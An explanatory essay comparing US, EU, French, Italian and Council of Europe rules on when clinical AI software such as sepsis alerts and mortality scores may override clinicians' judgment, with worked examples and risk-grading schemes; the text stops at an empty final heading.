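# Rules on when AI may override clinicians, from hospital alerts to the care of dying patients

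## How a machine comes to override a clinician

Hospitals, insurers and medical device makers use software that predicts how a patient will fare, sorts patients by risk or recommends a treatment. In some settings the output takes effect even though the doctor or nurse in charge disagrees, and lawmakers, regulators and hospitals now write rules on when that may happen. In one invented case, a 71-year-old woman has spent nine days on a ventilator with pneumonia and is unconscious and probably dying. Her doctor sees small signs that the infection is easing and wants to treat her for three more days. The hospital's software puts her chance of leaving the hospital alive at 4%, and under hospital policy, any figure below 5% is a reason to stop treatment.

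The score alone cannot take the patient off the ventilator. If it only appears on a screen, a doctor who disagrees can continue ventilation. But if the policy requires the doctor to stop unless a committee approves continuing, the score overrides the doctor's judgment, at least until the committee meets.

### Two meanings of "override"

Writers on the subject use "override" and its synonyms for two opposite events. In a machine override, a machine's output takes effect although the responsible clinician judges otherwise. Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014) ruled this out in the textbook chapter *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, concluding that "computer software should not be allowed to overrule a human decision". In a clinician override, a clinician decides contrary to a machine's output. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 would protect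 health workers from retaliation when they override an AI recommendation, according to the summary on Congress.wiki (2025).

A clinician's legal right to disregard an alert does not by itself prevent software from blocking the clinician's decision. A nurse may be free to disregard an alert, for example, but still have to use ordering software that will not let her order go through.

### Four routes

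A machine can override a clinician by acting on the patient directly. For example, an insulin pump that reads glucose from a sensor can cut the dose overnight when the doctor who prescribed the pump would have left it unchanged.

It can block an order. A doctor prescribes a large dose of morphine for a patient who has taken opioids for years, and the ordering system refuses to pass the prescription to the pharmacy. (A software block that the user cannot pass, or can pass only with someone else's permission, is a hard stop.)

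An employer can require staff to obey a machine. For example, a ward's protocol may oblige a nurse to start intravenous fluids when an alert warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even if she thinks the patient's heart is failing and fluids will make him worse.

A machine can also override a clinician when an insurer uses its prediction to decide how long to pay for care. For example, a program predicts that a woman with a broken hip needs 17 days in a nursing home. The insurer ends payment on day 18, and her family takes her home, although her doctor wanted her to stay two more weeks.

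Once installed, the pump and the ordering system need no further human decision to override a clinician. The sepsis alert and the hip prediction are only information until an employer or an insurer attaches a consequence to them. A rule written for one kind of system may therefore not cover the other. Requiring an off switch on every device would not help the nurse bound by a protocol, or the woman with the broken hip, whose doctor's order still formally stands. Banning protocols that require clinicians to obey a machine would not affect the pump.

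Some clinicians already expect pressure from protocols. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used a machine-learning system in routine care. Several feared that regulatory agencies might use such systems to standardise care even when a clinician disagrees. They thought this could lead to overtreatment, especially when an alert comes before the clinician has recognised any illness.

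### Who can decide what

The woman on the ventilator could refuse it if she were awake. Since she is not, a surrogate makes the choice on her behalf. The clinician diagnoses, prescribes and orders treatment under a professional licence. In the United States, the states govern that licence. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over products but not over the practice of medicine, as Friedman (2024) points out in *An Overview of Clinical Decision Support Software*, a history he wrote for the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter.

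The employer, usually a hospital, chooses which software to install, where to set its thresholds and what staff must do when it raises an alert, often with little outside help. The law professor I. Glenn Cohen told the Harvard Gazette in *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that no federal regulator reviews the vast majority of medical AI. People in large hospital systems had told him that properly vetting one complex new algorithm can cost between $300,000 and $500,000. Many small hospitals cannot pay that, so they may know little about how well the software works, even though they have the most power over how far staff must follow it.

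An insurer decides what it will pay for. It does not write medical orders, but few patients can pay for months of care themselves.

Before any patient arrives, the developer chooses which data the software uses, which outcome it predicts and often which score counts as high. A developer who sets the threshold at 5%, for example, helps decide what happens to everyone who scores 4%. Because developers make such choices, Graber and Bailey (2016) argued in *The wizard behind the curtain* that some software designers are health care providers and owe patients the same ethical duties as doctors.

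### Decision support and its errors

Most of the software at issue consists of clinical decision support systems, which give predictions, classifications or recommendations to help decide on a patient's care. The category is broad. FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), repeats a 2014 government list that includes computerised reminders, order sets for particular conditions and diagnostic support.

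Some of these products are legally medical devices and some are not. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in 2016, software of this kind is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not process medical images or signals such as a heart trace, and it must work from ordinary medical information. Its maker must intend it to support clinicians or give them recommendations, which FDA takes to mean that it is "not intended to replace or direct" their judgement. The maker must also intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it. FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this last criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

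FDA intends to oversee some software that predicts death, but not all of it. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant from the patient's characteristics and published evidence, if a professional reviews the estimate and uses it for planning. It does intend to oversee software that uses near real-time body measurements to predict death in hospital and guide staff in escalating care immediately. The 4% score in the invented case could belong to either group, depending on what it measures and how quickly its maker expects staff to act.

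Makers of regulated products often print a similar reservation on the label. Friedman collected examples, the earliest from 2014. The label of CLEWICU, a prediction product, carries the warning that "no therapeutic decisions should be made based solely on" its predictions. FDA has also written such limits into regulations. Under its definition, software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list does not remove any case from the list.

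All of this depends on what the maker intends and what the product does. A hospital can buy software with a faultless label and then order its nurses to follow the output, and the product will not have changed. Although the label describes the clinician as responsible for the decision, she cannot use it to challenge an employer who has already made that decision.

A system of this kind makes two sorts of error, false alarms and misses, and reducing one usually increases the other. For example, a hospital might run a mortality score on 1,000 ventilated patients, of whom 200 will die regardless of treatment and 800 will live if treatment continues. If the score correctly predicts death for 180 of the 200 and wrongly predicts it for 80 of the 800, there are 20 misses, and the 80 false alarms make up 31% of all 260 warnings. If the hospital then raises the threshold for a warning, false alarms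 might fall to 16 while misses rise to 80. No threshold removes both. A false alarm that prompts a second look takes a few minutes, but one that ends treatment kills a patient who would have lived, so the same score can be safe as advice and dangerous as an instruction.

Clinicians are the usual safeguard against a machine's errors, but automation bias weakens that safeguard. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. A doctor who has noticed her patient improving may see the 4% and conclude that she imagined the improvement. Strictly, the machine has not overridden her, because she no longer disagrees by the time she acts, but the result for the patient is the same.

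*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* quotes a clinician worried about over-reliance on AI in sepsis care, who said many people "will quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do".

That impression comes from an interview, and trials have since tried to measure the effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, concludes that a nominal "human-in-the-loop" is not enough when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, face too many outputs or lack the time to question them.

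### Where the idea that people must decide comes from

People distrusted diagnosis by machine before there were computers. Goodman and colleagues open their chapter by quoting the surgeon William Arbuthnot-Lane, who wrote in 1936 that the good physician would never be "a diagnostic robot". The physician Randolph Miller, a co-author of the chapter, contributed much to the modern argument.

In *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985) asked when it is appropriate to use a medical program, who should use it, what legal status its advice has and how anyone could tell whether it was safe. They thought few if any definitive answers were available.

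James Mazoué attacked what he and Miller both called the "Standard View", that diagnostic programs may be useful adjuncts to human diagnosticians but cannot replace them. Mazoué pointed out that human diagnosis is prone to many errors. He also claimed that collecting the data and working out the diagnosis are independent tasks, so a person could do the first and a computer the second in "human-assisted computer diagnosis". By 1990 Miller had replied that diagnosis involves more than attaching the name of a disease to a list of findings, and that doing it efficiently and ethically requires a broad knowledge of people as well as of diseases. He added that the programs of the day did not justify Mazoué's optimism.

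The point about knowing people would apply to any program that sees only what somebody has entered in the record. Anyone who now relies on the point about the programs of 1990 needs new evidence. The 2014 chapter's argument also depends on evidence that could change. Goodman and colleagues wrote that trained human beings "remain, so far, best able" to provide health care, and "hence" software should not overrule them. If that premise failed, their conclusion would need other support.

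FDA reached a similar idea while deciding which software it could leave alone. It announced a draft policy on computer products in September 1987 and issued a further draft in 1989. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) quotes the 1989 test, under which the agency would not actively oversee certain software if its makers intended it "to involve competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". The draft's example was a clinician using judgement and experience to check and interpret the output.

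This exemption was for manufacturers and gave clinicians no right to refuse anything. FDA was relying on the clinician's check in place of its own, so if the clinician could not detect an error, the patient had neither protection. By 1996 the agency had acknowledged that software had become so complex that it was increasingly hard to decide when practitioners understood a program well enough to know that a significant error had occurred. Some manufacturers had also used the draft policy, probably out of confusion, to market accessories to regulated devices without the required submission.

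The Cures Act kept this idea by requiring that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation, as *Genetic database software as medical devices* explains. That article also reports the objection that inscrutable algorithms are "eroding" the exception, since a reviewer cannot meaningfully second-guess a result if she cannot follow how it was derived. FDA had the same worry in 1996, though the cases are now harder.

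Many practitioners still hold the view Miller defended. Almost all the physicians in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study, wanted a human doctor to keep final responsibility and wanted to be able to overrule the system at all times. The researchers also concluded that a physician's perception of control mattered more than her actual control. A hospital that tests its override rule by asking staff whether they feel in charge may therefore learn very little about how much control they have.

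### The case for letting the machine prevail

Mazoué's point about human error has become stronger as the software has improved. If a machine is right more often than the clinician, a rule that always favors the clinician's judgment will harm some patients whom the machine would have helped. Friedman writes that once AI devices consistently outperform humans, American society will have to decide whether the federal government should regulate them differently from how it has regulated medical devices so far. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, nine of eleven data scientists at first said that diagnosis would always require a human, and the share rose in later rounds. One dissenter objected that "having 100% human supervision defeats the purpose" of the technology.

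Suppose a machine and a doctor each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients. Both are right for 75 patients and both are wrong for 5. Only the machine is right for 15, and only the doctor is right for the other 5. The machine is therefore right for 90 patients and the doctor for 80. If one of them must always prevail and all errors do equal harm, it should be the machine.

But a doctor who sees the machine's answer can choose when to accept it. If she accepts it in the 15 cases where the machine is right and keeps her own answer in the 5 where she is right, the pair scores 95, better than either alone. If she keeps her own answer in those 5 but accepts the machine's in only 5 of the 15, the pair scores 85, worse than the machine alone. The accuracy argument for letting clinicians override the machine therefore depends on whether they can tell when they are right to disagree,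 which the machine's higher average accuracy does not settle.

The machine's average score may also not hold at a particular hospital. Cohen warned in the Harvard Gazette interview that the same medical AI can give very different results in different hospitals, depending on their resources, staffing and training. The machine that scores 90 where its developers tested it might score 75 elsewhere, and in that case the judgment of the doctor who scores 80 should prevail.

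Some errors also do more harm than others. If the doctor in the invented case is wrong, three more days on the ventilator prolong her patient's dying and occupy a bed that someone else may need. If the score is wrong and the hospital follows it, a woman who would have recovered dies. Someone can therefore consistently accept the argument from accuracy for choosing an antibiotic and reject it here.

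## Choosing reserved decisions by risk

The risk-based approach sets duties according to how likely and how serious the harm from a system is. A hospital that follows it describes what the system is for, grades how badly a wrong output could hurt a patient and how much the output influences the decision, and then sets how much control a person must keep. The decisions with the highest risk become reserved decisions, which only a person may make, and the rest can be left to software.

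Three systems can serve as test cases. An appointment scheduler picks times for outpatient visits. A sepsis alert monitors a ward patient's vital signs and blood tests and warns the nurse when sepsis looks likely. A life-support adviser estimates whether a ventilated patient will leave the hospital alive and recommends whether to continue life support, like the software in the invented case of the woman with pneumonia.

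### Describing the use

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, gives manufacturers a template for describing their software in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). A full description covers the medical purpose, the disease and its current state, the patients, the users and the setting. It also covers when during care the output arrives, whether it adds to current practice or replaces it, and whether users can follow the software's logic.

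IMDRF treats otherwise identical products as different devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. Software that estimates survival to help a doctor prepare for a talk with the family is therefore a different device from the same software sold as a trigger for ending ventilation.

### Grading the harm and the influence

Risk managers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For software, IMDRF sees no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability of a failure. It suggests assuming that the software will fail, by setting that probability to 1, and estimating the rest from other factors where possible. The risk estimate then depends mostly on severity. If the scheduler fails, a patient might lose an appointment. If the sepsis alert misses a case, the patient may die of an infection that doctors could have treated. A wrong recommendation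 to stop ventilation also kills, and the error is harder to detect because the death matches the software's prediction.

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) uses a grid to combine the patient's condition with the significance of the software's information, and FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces it. A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoiding death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. Incurable, life-threatening conditions are also critical. A serious condition progresses moderately, is often curable and normally leaves time to notice a wrong recommendation. A non-serious condition changes slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

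Information used "to treat or diagnose" leads to immediate or near-term action. Information that "drives" clinical management guides the next test or treatment, for instance by showing early signs of a disease. Information that only "informs" triggers no such immediate or near-term action.

| What the information does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
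| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives the next test or treatment | III | II | I |
| Only informs | II | I | I |

IMDRF ranks software by its impact on patients, from Category I (the least) to Category IV (the greatest). Software that analyses brain images to choose treatment in acute stroke is in Category IV. Software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose is in Category II, and software that only sends a ventilated patient's carbon dioxide readings to a central store is in Category I.

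IMDRF's examples include none of the three test cases, but its definitions are clear enough to place them. The scheduler falls outside the grid, which covers only software with a medical purpose. The sepsis alert belongs in Category III because sepsis is a critical condition and an alert that picks up early signs of it drives clinical management. If the alert's maker claims that it diagnoses sepsis, it moves to Category IV.

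The life-support adviser is harder to classify. Its patients are in a critical condition, so it falls in Category II, level with the insulin calculator, if the maker says that the estimate informs doctors, and in Category III if the maker says that it guides the next step in treatment. Category IV would be hard to justify even for software whose output ended ventilation directly, because IMDRF's definition of treating refers to providing therapy and does not mention withdrawing it. Advice to let a patient die can therefore rank lower on the grid than a warning about infection. Someone who reserves only Category IV decisions would probably not reserve this one.

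### Setting the degree of human control

IMDRF's categories show how much is at stake but not who decides, so a rule also needs a scale of autonomy, meaning how far a system can act without a person. IMDRF distinguishes four degrees. An autonomous system's output affects care without any user stepping in. A conditionally autonomous system acts alone only in some cases, such as software that clears normal scans itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. A supervised system acts without approval, but a user watches and can stop it. With a non-autonomous system, a user considers the output while making the decision.

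In *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (2026), the legal scholar Chi Zhang proposes four levels of medical AI, based on how autonomously the system makes decisions and how far it affects the relationship between doctor and patient. Each level would also determine what doctors must tell patients and who is liable.

A scale that describes only the product misses cases where software overrides doctors because their employer orders them to follow it. The life-support adviser counts as non-autonomous on IMDRF's scale even where hospital policy obliges the doctor to follow its score. A hospital therefore has to grade the software together with its policy on using it.

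*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) links risk to control more directly. It grades a system's influence, the weight of its output relative to other evidence, as low, medium or high. It grades the consequence of a wrong decision the same way, considering how severe and how probable the harm would be and whether anyone could detect the error in time. Risk is high when influence and consequence are both high, and medium when influence is low but consequence is high.

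At the highest risk they require "human-in-command" control, in which a person keeps primary authority and the system only supports the decision. At medium to medium-high risk they require a "human-in-the-loop", who approves each output before anyone acts on it. At low to medium risk they accept a "human-on-the-loop", who monitors the system as it runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong.

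The appointment scheduler in the table below is Kandikatla and Radeljić's own example. They rated its influence as medium and its consequence as low, because a mistake would inconvenience patients without directly affecting their safety. The other two rows apply their matrix to the sepsis alert and the life-support adviser.

| System | IMDRF category | Risk on Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix | Human control |
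|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduler | None | Low to medium | People monitor it and step in |
| Sepsis alert | III, or IV if sold as a diagnosis | Medium-high, or high if staff must follow it | A person approves each action, or keeps primary authority |
| Life-support adviser | II or III | Medium if it is one factor among many, high if its score decides | A person approves each action, or keeps primary authority |

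Even the scheduler's grade depends on what it schedules. Delaying a routine eye test by a week is a nuisance, but delaying an appointment for suspected cancer by two months can do serious harm. A hospital that used the same software for both would need two grades, or the higher grade for everything. IMDRF puts medical software with several uses in the highest category that any of those uses reaches.

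More human control is not always safer. Kandikatla and Radeljić would require a person to confirm an autonomous car's collision avoidance, or to hold strict authority over it, but no driver could approve each swerve in time. They concede that human review can slow decisions in medical emergencies. So the severity of an error is a poor guide to how much control a person should have, unless that person also has time to act.

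### Oversight as a legal duty in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Device law requires this for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the sepsis alert and the life-support adviser would normally qualify. Annex III also lists high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients and decisions on who is eligible for public healthcare services. An ordinary appointment scheduler is neither a medical device nor on that list.

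Under Article 14, human oversight must aim "to prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be able to decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A ventilator program that nobody could override would not comply.

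Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A nurse whose employer disciplines her for departing from a sepsis alert hardly has authority over it, so Article 26 addresses some overrides that an off switch would not.

The Act does not, however, require the overseer to be the clinician responsible for the patient, and hospitals remain free to organise their own staff. A hospital could make a committee the overseer of the life-support adviser, and the doctor who wants three more days would still have to wait for the committee to meet. A rule meant to protect her judgment would have to make the responsible clinician the overseer.

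European clinicians cannot yet rely on either article. The high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

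### Clinician review in place of device review in the United States

European law requires both an outside assessment of the product and oversight by a clinician. In the United States, the clinician's oversight can replace that assessment if the software meets the four criteria of the Cures Act. The fourth is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes FDA's guidance on how makers can meet that criterion. The guidance says makers should explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their patients. They should also report any groups for which the software's performance is untested or highly variable. The output should flag missing or unexpected information in the patient's record. Some developers may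 also need to test usability. Software can therefore meet the criterion if clinicians are able to check it, even without proof that they check it on a busy ward.

FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The main change loosens the rules for software that gives only one recommendation. Previously, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software outside device regulation could only offer a list of treatment recommendations. FDA still considers a single specific recommendation to fail the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

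This change could increase automation bias, because a doctor who sees one answer has only to accept it instead of choosing from a list. FDA describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause, following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt came, and notes that the bias grows when action is urgent. It therefore keeps urgent uses under device regulation. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from a few clinical measurements can benefit from the new policy, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

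The rule on urgency predates 2026. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that FDA moved the rule from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still did not clarify when a decision counts as time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental because the statutory test has not changed.

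The scheduler would normally fall outside device regulation because it is an administrative tool. The sepsis alert would be a device, because the nurse must act quickly. It would also fail the first criterion if it analysed a continuous signal from a bedside monitor.

The life-support adviser could avoid FDA's device requirements. A doctor and a family may take several days to decide whether to continue ventilation, which leaves time to review the basis for a recommendation. If the adviser used only ordinary records and well-understood evidence, its maker could argue that it meets all four criteria for exemption, or that FDA should not enforce the device requirements against it. The gravest of the three decisions might then receive the least federal scrutiny because it is made slowly. Congress left two ways to prevent this. Software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device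 remains a device, and the health secretary can order that a function be treated as a device if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. A version made for the patient's family would be a device in any case, since the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals.

### Authority that depends on evidence

The IMDRF grid categorises a system only by the patient's condition and the significance of the information the system provides. IMDRF recognises that the strength of the clinical evidence matters for safety, but neither that evidence nor the system's performance affects the category. A sepsis alert that misses one case in a hundred is therefore in the same category as one that misses half.

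In 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, proposed that an AI system's authority should depend on evidence and on defined conditions of use. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) reports that 81% of the physicians who responded to the AMA's 2026 survey used AI tools professionally, more than double the share in 2023.

Under the AMA's principle, a hospital might let a sepsis alert order a blood test without approval on adult wards where it had proved accurate. The hospital could not allow this on the children's ward until someone had tested the alert there, and it would have to withdraw permission on the adult wards if the alert's accuracy fell. It would also need evidence to justify requiring staff to follow an AI's output.

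That evidence would be hard to collect for the life-support adviser. Doctors can learn whether a 4% score was right only if they keep treating patients with that score. A hospital that stops treatment at scores of 5% or lower does not find out which of those patients would have lived, so under a rule of this kind the adviser might never be given the authority to decide.

### Who sets the grades

The 2014 grid depends on the manufacturer's own statement of what the software is for. A manufacturer that writes "inform" instead of "drive" lowers the life-support adviser from Category III to Category II, and it has a commercial reason to do so wherever a lower category means less regulation. The hospital may then use the product in a way the manufacturer never described.

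Kandikatla and Radeljić avoid part of this problem by defining risk by the decision an organisation uses the system for, so the organisation has to grade its own use. But a hospital also has its own interests, such as limiting the cost of intensive care beds. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that institutional priorities shape AI standards.

The grade for influence is the easiest to understate. A hospital can call a score one factor among many even if its doctors almost always follow it. If doctors first disagree with the adviser in 100 cases and then change their minds in 90, its influence is high, regardless of its label or the hospital's policy. A rule could require hospitals to measure how often doctors change their minds this way and to regrade the system whenever a protocol changes.

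The grid itself has a related flaw. IMDRF wants regulators to categorise risk before they count any safeguards. But software that only informs a clinician gets a lower category largely because she reviews the output before it affects the patient, and her review is a safeguard. If automation bias makes her accept most outputs, the software is placed in a lower category because of a check that hardly works.

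Defenders of the method can reply that an explicit grade can at least be challenged. A doctor who thinks the adviser belongs in Category III can argue from the definition, which she could not do if the hospital had only approved the software. IMDRF offers a shared vocabulary for the dispute. It does not claim to prescribe one correct category for each device, because countries differ in their laws and philosophies.

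They can also point out that reviewing every output the same way takes staff time away from the riskiest decisions. Suppose a hospital's scheduler produces 2,000 bookings a week and its life-support adviser produces 20 recommendations, and a person needs three minutes to review each one. The bookings would take 100 hours and the recommendations one. Staff who had to review both would probably rush both. If the hospital monitored the scheduler without reviewing each booking, staff would have time to spend an hour or more on each patient whose life is at stake.

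### Average risk and harm to minorities

A system with a low average error rate can still be dangerous for a small group. Suppose 1,000 ventilated patients would all survive if treatment continued, and the adviser wrongly predicts death for 50 of them, an error rate of 5%. If 38 of the errors fall on the 950 patients in a majority group and 12 on the 50 in a minority group, the error rates are 4% and 24%. A hospital that looks only at the average will not see that a minority patient is six times as likely to receive a false prediction of death.

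Manufacturers often disclose too little for anyone to make this comparison. Chambers cites a review of 692 FDA-authorised AI devices, which found race or ethnicity data for only 3.6% of them, no information on subjects' ages for 81.6%, and none on socioeconomic position for 99.1%. These figures don't show whether the devices harm minorities, so a hospital would usually have to find out for itself.

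The risk-based approach can partly accommodate this objection. IMDRF asks makers to consider subgroups and combinations of them, such as people of a certain age and sex with a certain condition. It counts unwanted bias in a decision-making system as a harm even when no patient is directly injured. The 2014 grid already treats fragility in the intended patients as a sign that a condition is critical. A hospital could go further and base the degree of human control on the error rate in the worst-served group, which is 24% in the example.

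Small groups make that difficult, however. With 12 errors among 50 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, and a rate calculated from five patients would be almost useless. Someone also has to choose which groups to count. A patient with a rare disability may resemble so few people in the data that no subgroup rate describes her.

A doctor may know a rare patient better than an AI does, but the doctor also judges by past patients and may have seen none like this one. Defenders of the risk-based approach can therefore argue that a rare patient is at risk whoever decides, and that rules should require more evidence and more human control when data are scarce. Critics answer that, because of what each patient is owed, an acceptable error rate alone does not justify leaving a decision about someone's life to a machine.

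## Choosing reserved decisions by rights

The rights-based approach sets limits according to what each person is owed, regardless of the system's average accuracy. Someone choosing reserved decisions this way starts with a patient rather than a type of software, and asks what others owe the patient, who holds the right to it, whether the holder can waive it, and what remedy follows a violation.

Suppose the woman on the ventilator has a right to a decision by a person who has examined her and can give reasons. Her doctor could not waive that right by agreeing to follow the 4% score, though she could waive it herself if she were awake. If the hospital decided to stop treatment on the score alone, the remedy would be a new decision by a person, which could help her only if the ventilator stayed on until then. All of this would hold even if the score were right 99 times out of 100.

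### Automated decisions in European data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already includes a right of this kind. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

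The limits are tighter for health data. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the patient's explicit consent, or where the use is necessary for a substantial public interest and based on a proportionate law. A contract alone is not enough, and Article 22 has no exception for emergencies.

Consent also has to be specific. A request for consent needs to explain that the decision will be entirely automated, according to *When can we carry out this type of processing?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data regulator, on the older UK version of Article 22. A hospital admission form that only mentioned "digital tools" would not meet this requirement. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, but Article 22B, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, still restricts significant automated decisions that use health data.

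For years it was unclear whether Article 22 prohibited these decisions outright or only gave people a right they had to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) described both readings in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* and called the consequences far-reaching. An unconscious patient cannot invoke a right, so unless someone acted for her, only a prohibition would protect her.

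The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, read Article 22 as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted that this was the Court's first chance to interpret the article.

A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

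The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank would have to but would generally not have the information.

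### What the ruling would mean for a clinical score

The case was about credit, so applying it to medicine takes some inference. Suppose a company calculates mortality scores from records that hospitals send it, and doctors at one hospital stop ventilation in almost every case where the score is below 5%. The company corresponds to SCHUFA and the hospital to the bank. By the Court's reasoning, the company makes a solely automated decision each time it produces a score for that hospital, even though a doctor signs the order to stop.

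*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, advice from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated when it is "carried out without human intervention". A hospital that read only that description could easily, but mistakenly, think a doctor's signature was enough human intervention.

The company would need explicit consent, which an unconscious patient cannot give, or a law authorising such scores in the substantial public interest. Without either, the hospital could keep the software but would have to change how its doctors use the score, so that it no longer determined the outcome.

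The Court did not say how often a user must follow a score before she "draws strongly" on it. Doctors may reach the same conclusion as the score independently, so how often they change their minds after seeing it would be better evidence than how often they agree with it.

Who runs the software also matters. If the hospital calculates the scores itself, it has the information needed to explain them and a duty to do so, and the gap that worried the Court largely disappears. The hospital could then argue that its decision includes a doctor's judgment. The patient could reply that the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability.

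Even a patient who won that argument might not get her own doctor's judgment. Article 22 entitles her to human intervention by the organisation that controls the data, which could assign a doctor who has never met her. Article 22 gives no rights to a clinician who disagrees with the score.

### France and Italy

France and Italy have written AI rules specifically for medicine. In *Regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the doctor-patient relationship?*, Fasan (2025) compares France's 2021 bioethics law with the bill that became Italy's Law 132 of 2025.

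Article L. 4001-3 of France's public health code requires health professionals who use AI for prevention, diagnosis or treatment to tell the patient about it and about the interpretation of its results. It also requires that the professionals know the system is in use and have access to its results and the patient data it used. The system's designers must make sure users can understand how it works.

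Fasan sees the French law as guaranteeing human control, but the duties she lists concern who must know what. A French doctor who explains the 4% score to a family has met those duties even if hospital policy then makes her follow the score against her own judgment.

Article 7 of the Italian bill went further and left final medical decisions to health professionals, with AI in a supporting role. It barred discriminatory use of AI in deciding who gets access to care, and required data to be reliable and periodically checked. Patients would have a right to know that AI was in use, how it could benefit their diagnosis and treatment, and the logic behind its decisions. Fasan was describing the bill, so these points may differ from the enacted text of Law 132.

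A rule like the Italian one makes every medical decision a reserved decision, so nobody has to argue about grades of risk. The rule is hard to reconcile with an insulin pump that adjusts the dose on its own overnight, unless prescribing the pump counts as the decision. Like the AI Act's rule on oversight, it also does not specify which professional decides, so a committee could still overrule the doctor at the bedside.

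Some lawyers doubt that patients even have a right to know about the use of AI. Fasan cites I. Glenn Cohen's argument that informed consent law in the United States does not require doctors to disclose it, because AI is one input among many, like their training or the journal articles they read. This is plausible when software only informs a doctor, but much less plausible when hospital policy makes its score binding, because doctors don't have to follow a journal article.

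### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, bases its work on the Oviedo Convention of 1997. Under Article 5, any medical intervention requires free and informed consent, which the patient may withdraw at any time. Article 4 requires interventions to follow professional standards.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, a report for the Council, Mittelstadt (2021) found it unclear whether AI developers would be bound by the same professional standards as doctors. He also warned that AI could encourage doctors and patients to discuss health only in measurable terms, which would weaken the patient's own account of how she is. He thought it appropriate for the Council to introduce binding requirements where AI clearly affects rights under the convention.

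The Council of Europe's *Report on the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024) is not binding, and its opinions are those of its expert authors. They want patients to be able to accept or refuse AI in their care and, where possible, to get a second opinion without it. When the risks are high, patients should be able to oppose treatment decisions that depend on AI. They also want hospitals to encourage doctors to use their discretion and oppose an AI output when it is uncertain enough, such as a possible false positive on a scan.

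These proposals protect both the patient's right to refuse and the doctor's. The authors say the main practical obstacle is that patients cannot really refuse AI if no alternative is easily available or if their doctor can no longer provide care without it. A hospital that promises a right to refuse therefore has to keep staff who can work without the software.

### What risk rules may miss

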